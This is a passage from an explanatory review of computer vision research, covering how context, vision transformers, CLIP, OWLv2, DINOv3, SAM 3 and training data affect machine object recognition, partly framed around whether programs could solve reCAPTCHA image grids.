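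YOLOv3, adapted to the same task, averaged only 26% in the size experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found that it used context poorly for small objects. Yet detectors of this design passed most of Google's live challenges. The two tasks are too different to compare exactly, but a program evidently did not need to use context as people do to pass an image grid challenge.

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, continued this work with computer-generated apartments. They could lift a mug into the air, put a microwave in the bathroom or make an apple four times its normal size, much as Biederman had done with drawings. Each change made people less accurate. Small objects were slightly harder to name when they floated than when they appeared on a plain background, and much harder when they were also in the wrong place.

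Their network, CRTNet, makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its scene, then combines them:

final answer = p × (answer from the object) + (1 − p) × (answer from the object and scene)

The network estimates p, its confidence in the first answer, from the object's features. The scene has little influence when p is 0.9 but largely decides the result when p is 0.2. This resembles the weighting in the soap example. Convolutional networks still extract the features from both inputs, and a transformer combines them.

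*When Pigs Fly* reports "human-level performance" in its abstract, but CRTNet was less accurate than people in the computer-generated apartments, especially on small objects. On the pasted photographs from the 2019 study, it beat people in 15 of 16 combinations of object size and scene.

The published scores also show separately how much a fitting scene helps accuracy and how much a wrong one hurts it. The table gives accuracy for objects about two degrees wide in the visual field, the second smallest size. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, from accuracy with the object's rectangle alone.

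| | Object alone | Original scene | Wrong scene | Gain from original scene | Change with wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.9% | 66.8% | 22.3% | +27.9 | −16.6 |
| CRTNet | 56.7% | 78.4% | 41.2% | +21.7 | −15.5 |
| CATNet | 22.1% | 53.0% | 10.9% | +30.9 | −11.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.5% | 44.3% | 20.1% | +27.8 | +3.6 |
| DenseNet | 46.4% | 45.4% | 39.7% | −1.0 | −6.7 |

DenseNet, a convolutional network, received only the object's rectangle with a few surrounding pixels, so it had almost no context to use. The other three networks gained about as much from the original scene as people did. Faster R-CNN, an object detector from 2015, gained 28 points. The wrong scene reduced people's performance more than that of any network.

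People kept an advantage with the smallest objects, where context matters most. The original scene raised their accuracy by 46 points, from 10.1% to 56.0%, while CRTNet gained 33 points and reached 50.2%. This was the only combination of object size and scene in which people beat CRTNet.

The absolute scores need to be read with some caution, because people saw each image for a fifth of a second and could type any word, whereas the networks chose from a fixed list of labels and had trained on similar photographs. Bomatter and colleagues call a completely fair comparison "close to impossible". Comparing the gains and losses within each row is safer but still imperfect, because a score that starts near the top or bottom of the scale can move less in that direction.

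Their argument that CRTNet shares people's pattern of errors is weaker. Across twelve conditions in the apartments, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89. But a version that answered from the object alone had the same correlation, so this figure can't show that the network used the scene as people do.

### Did machines lack contextual grounding?

The networks of 2018 to 2021 already had some contextual grounding, as Liu and colleagues use the term. They could often predict an object's class from the background alone, and several gained as much from a fitting scene as people did. Their failures in strange scenes are also evidence of this, because the scene would not affect a network that didn't use it.

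A weaker version of the claim has better support. The scene helped people more when the object was tiny, a problem similar to recognising a bus from the sliver in one reCAPTCHA square. People also seem better at overruling a misleading scene when they have time. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context but take longer to do so. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports a similar effect for rotated objects, which people named correctly 98.9% of the time with unlimited viewing but much less often after seeing them for 40 milliseconds. A website visitor has several seconds, so the brief glimpses in these experiments probably understate how well people can solve a CAPTCHA.

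Even the weaker version does little to explain why Google's reCAPTCHA photographs should have stopped machines. Networks struggled most with objects in unusual settings or positions, such as cows on beaches and chairs on their backs. reCAPTCHA mostly showed buses and traffic lights on ordinary streets, where the surroundings would usually have helped a program find them.

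## How vision transformers and web-scale pre-training work, 2020 to 2025

Nearly all the networks in the experiments of 2018 to 2021 were convolutional. By then, language programs had moved to the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. On 20 October 2020 the mathematician David Mumford wrote that transformers had not "made any impressive headway in computer vision". *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (Mumford, 2020) describes the central problem of vision as separating and then identifying objects in cluttered images, which is close to what an image grid challenge requires.

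Images were difficult for transformers because of their size. A transformer compares every item in its input with every other item. A sentence has perhaps thirty words, but a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and therefore about 2.5 billion pairs. Mumford expected transformers to do better if they trained on films or footage from moving robots, because motion separates an object from its background.

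The same month, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described a transformer that avoided most of those comparisons and was trained only on still photographs.

### From a photograph to 196 patches

The vision transformer compares patches instead of pixels. It cuts the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. These form 38,416 pairs, about 65,000 times fewer than the pixels do. For an image of height H and width W and patches P pixels wide, the number of patches is

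N = HW / P²

A colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In a step called linear embedding, the network multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to produce a vector that represents the patch.

That vector doesn't record where the patch was, so the network adds a position code, another list of numbers that differs for each place in the grid. The codes start out with no information about which places are neighbours, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches in the same row or column had similar codes, so the network had learned the layout of the grid from the pictures. Leaving the codes out lowered accuracy in one test from 64.2% to 61.4%. The loss was small even though the network had no information about how the patches were arranged, which suggests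 that the patches alone, in any order, are often enough to identify the main object in a photograph.

The network also adds one vector, called the class token, that does not represent any patch. It starts out the same for every image and takes in information from the patches as it passes through the layers. A final layer then calculates the label from it.

### One step of self-attention

The 197 vectors exchange information through self-attention. The network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. For patch i, the weight on patch j is

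wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

and the result is the weighted sum of the values:

new information for patch i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query, and dividing by √d keeps the products from growing with that length. The weights for each patch add up to 1.

Suppose a photograph of a motorcycle has only three patches. The first contains a dark curve that could be part of a tyre or a garden hose, and its query is (2, 1).

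| Patch | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark curve | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| Handlebars | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 0.87 | (0, 1) |
| Sky | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum is (0.10, 0.87), which the network adds to the vector the patch already had. If the second number stood for "part of a motorcycle", the dark curve would have started at 0 and received 0.87 from the handlebars. These numbers are invented, and training determines what they stand for in a real network.

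The formula does not include distance, so information about the handlebars arrives in a single layer whether they are in the next patch or on the far side of the picture. In a convolutional network with filters three pixels wide, each layer carries information only one pixel further in each direction, so covering 150 pixels would take 150 layers. Real convolutional networks shrink the image along the way and need far fewer layers, but still several.

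The smallest network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested had twelve layers, each running twelve attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. After each round of attention, a small ordinary network processed each patch's vector separately.

The researchers also measured the distance between patches that exchanged information. Some heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image, while others drew only on nearby patches, much as early convolutional layers do. In the upper half of the network, most heads drew on patches across the image. The trained network therefore combines distant parts of a scene, as context grounding requires. But this measurement can't show whether the surrounding street helps the network recognise a bus. Testing that takes experiments like those of Zhang and colleagues.

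Finer detail requires more computation. Doubling the width and height of an image produces four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs of patches. In practice computation grew more slowly, because much of it is done on single patches. The sixteenfold growth was only beginning to show in the largest models at the largest image sizes. Reducing the patch width from 32 pixels to 16 also roughly quadrupled the computation for pre-training, and raised the smallest network's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.73% to 84.15%.

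### Worse on a million images, better on 300 million

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their networks on three collections of labelled photographs. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet, meaning they trained it further on examples of that task. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of two sizes of vision transformer.

| Pre-training collection | Images | Base (86 million weights) | Large (307 million weights) |
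|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| JFT-300M, private to Google | 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the vision transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the large one did worse than the small one. When trained on 300 million images, the large one did clearly better than the small one and was better than most convolutional networks. In a second experiment, which used random subsets of the Google collection, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed after training on 9 million images, but better after 90 million.

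The researchers attribute this to the assumptions built into each design. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and applies the same filters everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn that a wheel in the left corner looks like a wheel in the right one. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples. It learns poorly from only a few, but with enough it can find patterns that a convolutional network would miss because of its built-in assumptions.

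In 2020, the main advantage of vision transformers over convolutional networks was that they needed less computation. Their lead in accuracy was small. The largest vision transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for BiT-L, a convolutional network pre-trained on the same 300 million images, and about 88.5% for Noisy Student, another convolutional network. Pre-training the transformer took the equivalent of 2,500 days on a single processor core, compared with 9,900 for BiT-L, though their training schedules also differed. When the researchers controlled for such differences, vision transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the computation to reach the same accuracy.

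The same network correctly identified 61.7% of the household objects in ObjectNet, about twice ResNet-152's 29% in 2019. It had also trained on over 200 times as many photographs, so the improvement can't be due to the architecture alone.

The paper undermined Mumford's remark less than one might think. The network only named what a whole photograph showed, and its labels still came from a fixed list. Dosovitskiy and colleagues left finding and outlining objects to later work.

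### Captions in place of a list

CLIP did not need a fixed list of categories. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), researchers at OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 images for each so that common subjects would not dominate.

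The researchers first trained a network to write the caption of each image. It learned slowly, because people can describe the same picture in many ways. Matching each picture to its caption was an easier task, and training on it was about twelve times as efficient.

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors of the same length. In each training step it takes N images and their N captions and calculates how similar every image is to every caption, using the angle between their vectors. It multiplies these similarities by a learned scale to get scores sᵢⱼ. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is for image i

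−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. If there are two captions, and the right one scores 3 and the wrong one scores 1, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both score the same, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. CLIP also calculates this loss for each caption over all the images, then averages the two losses. CLIP was trained with an N of 32,768, so each step has over a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are correct. A batch that large probably contains several images of buses, so the model must often use details to tell them apart.

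The trained model can then classify pictures zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples of the task. For example, it might compare a photograph of a bus at a junction with the phrases "a photo of a bus", "a photo of a traffic light" and "a photo of a fire hydrant", and find similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20. Multiplying these by 100, the largest scale that Radford and colleagues allowed, gives scores of 27, 25 and 20. Taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials gives probabilities of 88% for the bus, 12% for the traffic light and 0.1% for the hydrant.

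A user can make CLIP look for wheelbarrows just by typing another phrase. An ordinary classifier has a separate set of weights for each label, fixed during training, whereas CLIP's text network produces those weights from the phrase. "Zero-shot" does not mean that the model has never seen a wheelbarrow, since its 400 million training images presumably include many.

The percentages only compare the supplied phrases with each other. If the photograph showed only a dog, their three percentages would still add up to 100%. A program that has to decide whether a square contains a bus therefore also needs a threshold or a sensible alternative phrase.

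CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures without using any of the collection's 1.28 million labelled training examples. That matched the original ResNet-50, which had trained on them. The best earlier attempt of this kind had reached 11.5%. CLIP's accuracy depended partly on the wording of the phrases used to describe each category. "Crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Using better phrases and averaging over 80 of them added almost five percentage points.

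Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP was poor at counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car, though ordinary people can do several such tasks reliably. On most test datasets, it scored 10 to 25 points below a classifier trained on labelled examples using the same image vectors.

OpenAI trained five versions of CLIP with a convolutional image network and three with a vision transformer. All eight accept any phrase as a category, so training on captions removed the need for a fixed list with either type of network. The best version used a vision transformer, and the largest vision transformer took less than a third of the processor time to train that the largest convolutional network did.

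### Boxes for any phrase

CLIP reduces a photograph to a single vector, which is little help in locating objects. OWL-ViT, a detector built on CLIP, instead keeps the vector of every patch. From each one it calculates a box, which can be much larger than the patch, and a second vector to compare with the user's phrases. This makes it an open-vocabulary model, meaning it can search for any object named in words. An image 1,008 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels square, gives 5,184 candidate boxes. Most contain no object and score too low to keep.

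Such detectors lacked training data, because web images often come with captions but people have to draw the boxes around objects. In *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) used OWL-ViT to draw boxes on 10 billion web images. They took every run of up to ten words from the text beside an image and used these as search phrases. Text such as "red bus outside York station" would yield "red bus", "York station" and useless fragments such as "bus outside". They kept the highest-scoring phrase for each box and discarded boxes that scored too low. They then trained a new detector, OWLv2, on the results.

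A model that learns from an older model's guesses might copy the older model's mistakes. The text beside each image probably limits this, because it mostly names things likely to be in the picture. Minderer and colleagues compared this method with searching for a fixed list of 2,520 common objects. The list worked well for the objects on it but poorly for others.

To train on so many images, they skipped the half of the patches with the least variation, such as plain sky, and combined up to 36 photographs into one. Together with other efficiency measures, this roughly halved the computation per training example.

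Their main result concerns rare objects in the LVIS collection, for which neither the old model nor the new one had seen any boxes drawn by people. Average precision on these objects rose from 31.2% to 44.6%. The abstract credits self-training with the whole gain, but the detailed results show that self-training alone raised the score only to 34.9%. The rest came after fine-tuning on boxes that people had drawn around LVIS's more common objects, which the older model had not had. Fine-tuning also lowered the average score on 13 other collections from 53.0% to 50.1%.

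OWLv2 is the detector that Sivakorn and Gottlieb later ran on reCAPTCHA's four-by-four grids.

### Learning from pictures alone

A network can also learn without labels or captions. The masked autoencoder, introduced in 2021, hides about three quarters of an image's patches and trains a vision transformer to fill in the missing pixels. The main network processes only 49 of 196 patches, so training takes less compute. To fill in the missing corner of a bus, the model has to learn what the rest of a bus usually looks like and what tends to be next to it, so the task directly trains the model to use context.

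DINO, also from 2021, compares two crops of the same photograph. A student network processes one crop and a teacher network processes the other, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher is a running average of the student's own earlier weights, so training needs no human labels. A small crop may show a wheel while the larger one shows the whole bus, and the student must learn to connect the two. The outputs would also match if both networks produced the same output for every picture, which the designers prevent by continually adjusting the teacher's outputs.

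In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this method up at Meta. They started with about 17 billion public Instagram images, grouped them by similarity and drew a balanced selection of 1.689 billion. The main network has 6.7 billion weights, ten times as many as the largest vision transformer of 2020. The method uses no labels, but people's choices still shaped the data. The team added images similar to those in well-known test collections, and one training step in ten used only ImageNet's photographs.

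Longer training caused an odd problem. The network kept getting better at naming what a picture showed, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at saying which patches belonged to what. Patches of road began to resemble patches of bus. The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses a table of the similarities between every pair of patches in an image, known as a Gram matrix. If X contains one vector of length 1 per patch, the table is XXᵀ. The added loss is

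‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where S is the current student and G an earlier version whose patches were still distinct. It adds up the squared differences between the two tables. If two patches of a bus had a similarity of 0.9 in the earlier version and now have 0.6, they add 0.3² = 0.09. The vectors themselves can change freely as long as their similarities stay the same.

This raised the score on ADE20k, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a label, from 50.3 to 55.7. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

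Siméoni and colleagues then compared backbones by freezing each one and training only one simple layer on top. DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20k. Two leading backbones trained on images with captions, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, scored 42.7 and 38.9. Training on captions evidently teaches a network the names of objects much better than their boundaries, which matters for a test in which users must pick the squares that contain part of a bicycle.

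Researchers were still revising the method in 2026. *CODI* (2026) reports an alternative that beat Gram anchoring in segmentation by 1.2 points on a small vision transformer, and by 2.9 points when the network was trained from scratch. Experiments in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) suggest that how much Gram anchoring helps depends on the size of the model and on which earlier version of itself the model is trained to match. Large models also still have trouble with unfamiliar images. *GramLoop* (2026) cites evidence that large segmentation models are sensitive to disturbed images and that detectors lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the test images differ from the training images.

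### Outlines on request

Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) draw an exact outline around an object instead of a box. The first two versions, released in 2023 and 2024, outlined one object at a time, and a user had to find the object first and click on it or draw a box around it.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" instead of a click, and outlines every match in the picture. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a change from spatial interaction to semantic inference, and notes that skill in placing clicks no longer helps when training SAM 3. Meta's later *SAM 3.1* adds a way to track many objects together in video.

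SAM 3 uses a Perception Encoder backbone, which encodes both the picture and the phrase. Further transformer layers combine them and produce a set of candidate objects. The designers found that two parts of the job conflict. "Contextual cues from the entire image are important" for deciding whether something is a school bus, they write, but finding its edges is a local matter. They therefore gave the first decision to a separate vector, the presence token, and multiply the two results:

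score of a candidate = P(the object is in the image) × P(this candidate matches, if it is)

If the model is 90% sure that the picture contains a school bus and 80% sure of a certain candidate, the candidate scores 0.72. In a test with shorter training runs, the change made the model better at judging whether an object was there and slightly worse at outlining it. The overall score rose by only 1.5 points.

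The training data made more difference. People and AI models together produced 52 million outlines covering 4 million different phrases. Some of the AI models checked the outlines, and others suggested phrases for things that could plausibly have been in the picture but weren't. Adding up to 30 of these misleading phrases per image raised the overall score in one test from 28.3 to 43.0.

That score multiplies the accuracy of the outlines by a measure of how reliably the model judges whether the object is present at all. On the test images that three people had labelled, the results were:

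| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| People | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 54.1 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 24.6 |
| OWLv2 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5, a general multimodal model | 13.0 |

People score well below 100 partly because a phrase can be ambiguous. For example, annotators may disagree about whether "mirror" includes the frame. SAM 3 more than doubled the best earlier result but reached only 74% of the human score. Carion and colleagues raised its score to 62.3 by having other AI models check its answers.

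This is evidence against the broadest claim that machines match people at recognising and locating objects in still images, at least as of November 2025. It is less relevant to CAPTCHAs, because the test uses a huge vocabulary and many deliberately misleading phrases, while reCAPTCHA has mostly used a couple of dozen street objects.

### Joining a backbone to a language model

A CAPTCHA also comes with an instruction. None of these backbones can follow an instruction longer than a phrase, but a multimodal model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, can. Builders usually make one by connecting an image backbone to a language model after each has been trained separately.

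The simplest connection is a learned matrix. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. The matrix converts each patch's vector to the same length, and the program places the results among the word vectors. The language model's attention then treats patches and words alike. When the model processes the word "motorcycle" in a question, the word's query can match the keys of the patches that show handlebars. Training on captioned images, and later on questions and answers about images, adjusts the matrix and often the language model too.

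Every patch takes up space in the language model's input. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image 336 pixels wide and high adds 576 vectors. An image 1,008 pixels wide and high adds 5,184, which is more than most written questions and answers combined. Designers therefore often merge neighbouring patches or shrink the image, which loses some fine detail.

Flamingo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, avoided this by leaving the patches out of the text. DeepMind first trained an image network and a text network together, as in CLIP, then discarded the text network and froze the image network and a large language model. It trained only the new parts between them, including attention layers in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image. Flamingo's image network was convolutional, so even this step did not require a vision transformer.

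Mumford had proposed something very similar in the October 2020 commentary. Mumford suggested connecting a robot's vision network to its movement network by adding transformer layers on top of both, with queries from one and keys from the other, so that neither network had to relearn everything.

A language model can also use a vision model as a tool. Carion and colleagues connected several multimodal language models to SAM 3. The language model turns a complicated request into a short phrase, SAM 3 returns outlines, and the language model checks them and tries another phrase if they look wrong. ReasonSeg tests whether a system can find objects that are described indirectly. Neither model had trained on that kind of task, but SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0, compared with 61.3 for the best earlier system.

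## Architecture or data? Comparisons that separate the two, 2021 to 2026

Vision transformers and very large training datasets came into use together, so a better score, such as the 2020 transformer's on ObjectNet, could usually have come from either. To find out which brought machines closer to people, researchers had to vary one and hold the other fixed.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, with a vision transformer that had about 86 million. The networks had also trained on different pictures, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation. Augmentation alters the training pictures, for example by pasting part of one over another, so that the network doesn't just memorise them. A fair comparison keeps network size and all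 these training conditions the same. Ideally the two networks are also equally accurate on ordinary photographs, because a network that does better on those usually does better on unusual ones too.

The training routine alone can make a large difference to accuracy. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 the way transformers were by then trained, with 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a newer optimiser and heavier augmentation. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% without any change to the network. Any study that compares a ResNet trained the old way with a transformer trained the new way therefore risks attributing to the architecture a gain that came from training.

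### Ninety people and 52 networks

For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 participants in a laboratory in Tübingen. Each participant sat in a darkened room, 107 cm from a screen. A picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and the participant clicked on one of 16 categories such as chair, dog or airplane. The researchers added the noise to limit how long the brain could process the picture, because most networks process a picture in a single pass. People might have scored higher with more time.

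The researchers used 17 sets of pictures that differed from the photographs networks usually train on. Five sets contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and objects with the texture of a different object. The other twelve contained photographs with changes such as blur, noise, low contrast, false colours or rotation. Between four and ten people worked on each set, and they all saw the same pictures, so the researchers could compare answers picture by picture.

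The 52 networks included 24 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, five vision transformers, eight networks trained without labels and five trained to resist adversarial examples. The other ten, including CLIP, were trained on much larger datasets. The table shows results for some of the networks.

| Network | Type | Training images | Accuracy on the 17 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
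| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 1 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 940 million | 67.7% |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 300 million | 82.9% |
| Small vision transformer | Transformer | 1 million | 57.9% |
| Large vision transformer | Transformer | 1 million | 70.6% |
| Large vision transformer | Transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | Transformer | 400 million | 70.8% |

By 2021, the large transformer trained on 14 million images could name distorted objects more accurately, on average, than people who had seen them for a fifth of a second, and Noisy Student was far more accurate than people.

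Geirhos and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to data. They fitted a regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor, to all 52 networks. Training on more than ImageNet had a clear effect on accuracy (p < 0.00000001), while using a transformer had no detectable effect (p = 0.86). Their main text also mentions a significant advantage for transformers, which the appendix shows came from a second regression predicting how closely a network's mistakes resembled people's.

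The regression is weaker evidence than those p-values suggest. Only six of the 52 networks were transformers, counting CLIP, and the large ones had many times more weights than ResNet-50. The effect of data also depended on the type of network. In the table, extra images added about 12 points to ResNet-50's score but less than 3 to the large transformer's. Of the transformers trained on ImageNet alone, only the two larger ones beat standard convolutional networks, though Geirhos and colleagues make the claim about such transformers in general. The small one scored 57.9%, below the 62.1% scored by DenseNet-201, a convolutional network.

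### Convolutional networks without the handicap

Liu, Mao and colleagues made a much more controlled comparison. They kept the new training routine fixed and changed ResNet-50 one part at a time until it resembled Swin, a vision transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image. Redistributing the layers among the network's stages raised accuracy from 78.8% to 79.4%, and cutting the image into patches at the start added 0.1 points. Applying each filter to one channel of the data at a time, and widening the network to compensate, raised accuracy to 80.5%. Reordering the layers then lowered it by 0.7 points, but using wider filters (seven positions across instead of three) reversed that loss. Transformers also have fewer activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, and removing most of these from the network raised accuracy to 81.3%. A few smaller changes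 raised it to 82.0%.

Swin, at the same size, scored 81.3%. The finished network, ConvNeXt, contains no attention. Nearly half of its 5.9-point improvement over the original ResNet-50 came from the training routine. Transformers deserve some credit for the rest, because every other change copied something from them. However, researchers had already tried each of these changes separately in convolutional networks.

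The two designs still scored similarly after pre-training on 14 million images, with the large ConvNeXt at 87.5% and the large Swin at 87.3%. In object detection, which is closer to what an image grid requires, a detector built on ConvNeXt reached an average precision of 54.8% and one built on Swin reached 53.9%. Versions of ConvNeXt built to match ordinary vision transformers scored within 0.2 points of them at all three sizes tested.

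*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested a possible defence of the transformer, that its advantage appears only with far more data. The Google DeepMind team trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images with increasing amounts of computation. Each doubling of computation reduced the networks' loss on unseen pictures by about the same proportion, a pattern earlier studies had found in language transformers.

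The largest NFNet scored 90.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and 90.4% with a change to the fine-tuning. Its pre-training took about 110,000 processor-core hours. The researchers estimated that a vision transformer scoring 90.2% would have needed 120,000 hours on the same chips, and one scoring 90.45% would have needed 280,000. The best NFNet result without extra data was 86.8%. Pre-training on billions of images therefore added more than three points, while the choice between these architectures made almost no difference to accuracy.

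The comparison was not perfectly even, because the transformers had trained on 3 billion images instead of 4 billion, and Smith and colleagues had tuned their networks for the newer chip on which they compared training times. They also tested accuracy only on ImageNet. Still, their result undermines the usual account of 2020, in which transformers overtake convolutional networks once there is enough data. That account was correct for the older convolutional networks that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, a 2025 review, still repeats it based on the 2020 experiments.

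### Robustness after equal training

Two networks can be equally accurate on ImageNet and still differ on unfamiliar pictures. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, for 100 passes through ImageNet. The networks scored 76.9% and 76.8% on its ordinary test pictures.

One group of tests used adversarial examples. After training on such examples, the transformer DeiT-S withstood a standard attack on 40.3% of pictures and the convolutional network ResNet-50 on 32.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with the smoother one that transformers use removed the gap. Another attack covers parts of a picture with misleading textures. Against it, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with some of the transformer's data augmentation raised its score to 52.4%. The transformer thus lost its lead in both tests once the convolutional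 network borrowed these details, although earlier researchers had attributed such differences to the transformer's architecture.

The transformer still did better on unfamiliar pictures. With the best training routine Bai and colleagues found for it, ResNet-50 correctly named 10.8% of photographs redone in painted styles, while DeiT-S named 13.0%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult real photographs, the scores were 6.3% and 12.2%. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not close the gap either. Bai and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures".

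The ImageNet-A result should count for little, because the dataset includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. ResNet-50 was therefore bound to do badly on it. This selection can't explain the result on the painted pictures, though.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), kept convolution but borrowed other parts of the transformer. Cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels raised one convolutional network's accuracy on the painted pictures from 10.6% to 17.0%, compared with 16.2% for a DeiT-S trained in the same way, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.2 points. After the researchers added larger filters and removed some activation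 and normalisation layers, their best network beat DeiT-S on all four tests of unfamiliar pictures, by between 0.5 and 4.0 points. Architecture therefore affects robustness, but the parts of the transformer that helped here did not include attention.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found "no clear winner" between ConvNeXt and the leading transformers. Both types also tended to rely on textures and backgrounds, so replacing convolution with attention apparently does not stop a network from, for example, identifying a cow by its pasture.

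### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar photographs than earlier networks did. It differed from them in the number of its training images, their variety, the use of captions, the loss function and the phrases users supply at test time. Fang and colleagues tested separately whether each of these five differences explained CLIP's robustness. Radford and colleagues had already found that neither architecture nor size affected it.

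To keep general accuracy from distorting the comparison, Fang and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness. They first fitted a curve, β, that predicts how well an ordinary network will do on the unfamiliar pictures from its ImageNet score. The effective robustness of a network f is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = accuracy on unfamiliar pictures − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

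Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a version of the ImageNet test with newly collected pictures, while CLIP loses about 6. An ordinary network that scores 75% on ImageNet would score about 63% on the new pictures, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would get about 69%. That difference of about 6 points would be the CLIP model's effective robustness.

To test whether captions improve robustness, the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs twice, once with this text as captions and once with ordinary class labels. The version trained on captions was no more robust than the other.

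They then trained a vision transformer on only the pictures from a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, which was known to produce more robust models. To teach it the names of objects, they used the 11% of photographs whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet category. The model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar sets, while CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%. For their accuracy, the two models were about equally robust, and more robust than networks trained on ImageNet.

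The other explanations did no better. Over a hundred experiments with different phrases produced no real gain, and neither did training on ImageNet with loss functions similar to CLIP's. Earlier work had also shown that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone could not explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that it came from the variety of the training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they allowed OpenAI to gather varied images without paying people to label them.

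The argument is convincing, though it relies on small models. The ResNet-50 trained on captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, far below CLIP, and the team could not train any models on OpenAI's private collection. "Variety" is also a vague explanation. Some of the robustness may come from training on pictures similar to those in the tests. Geirhos and colleagues point out that CLIP had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than networks trained on ImageNet.

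The finding also changes how to interpret the Tübingen regression. The larger collections in that study were more varied, so variety may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

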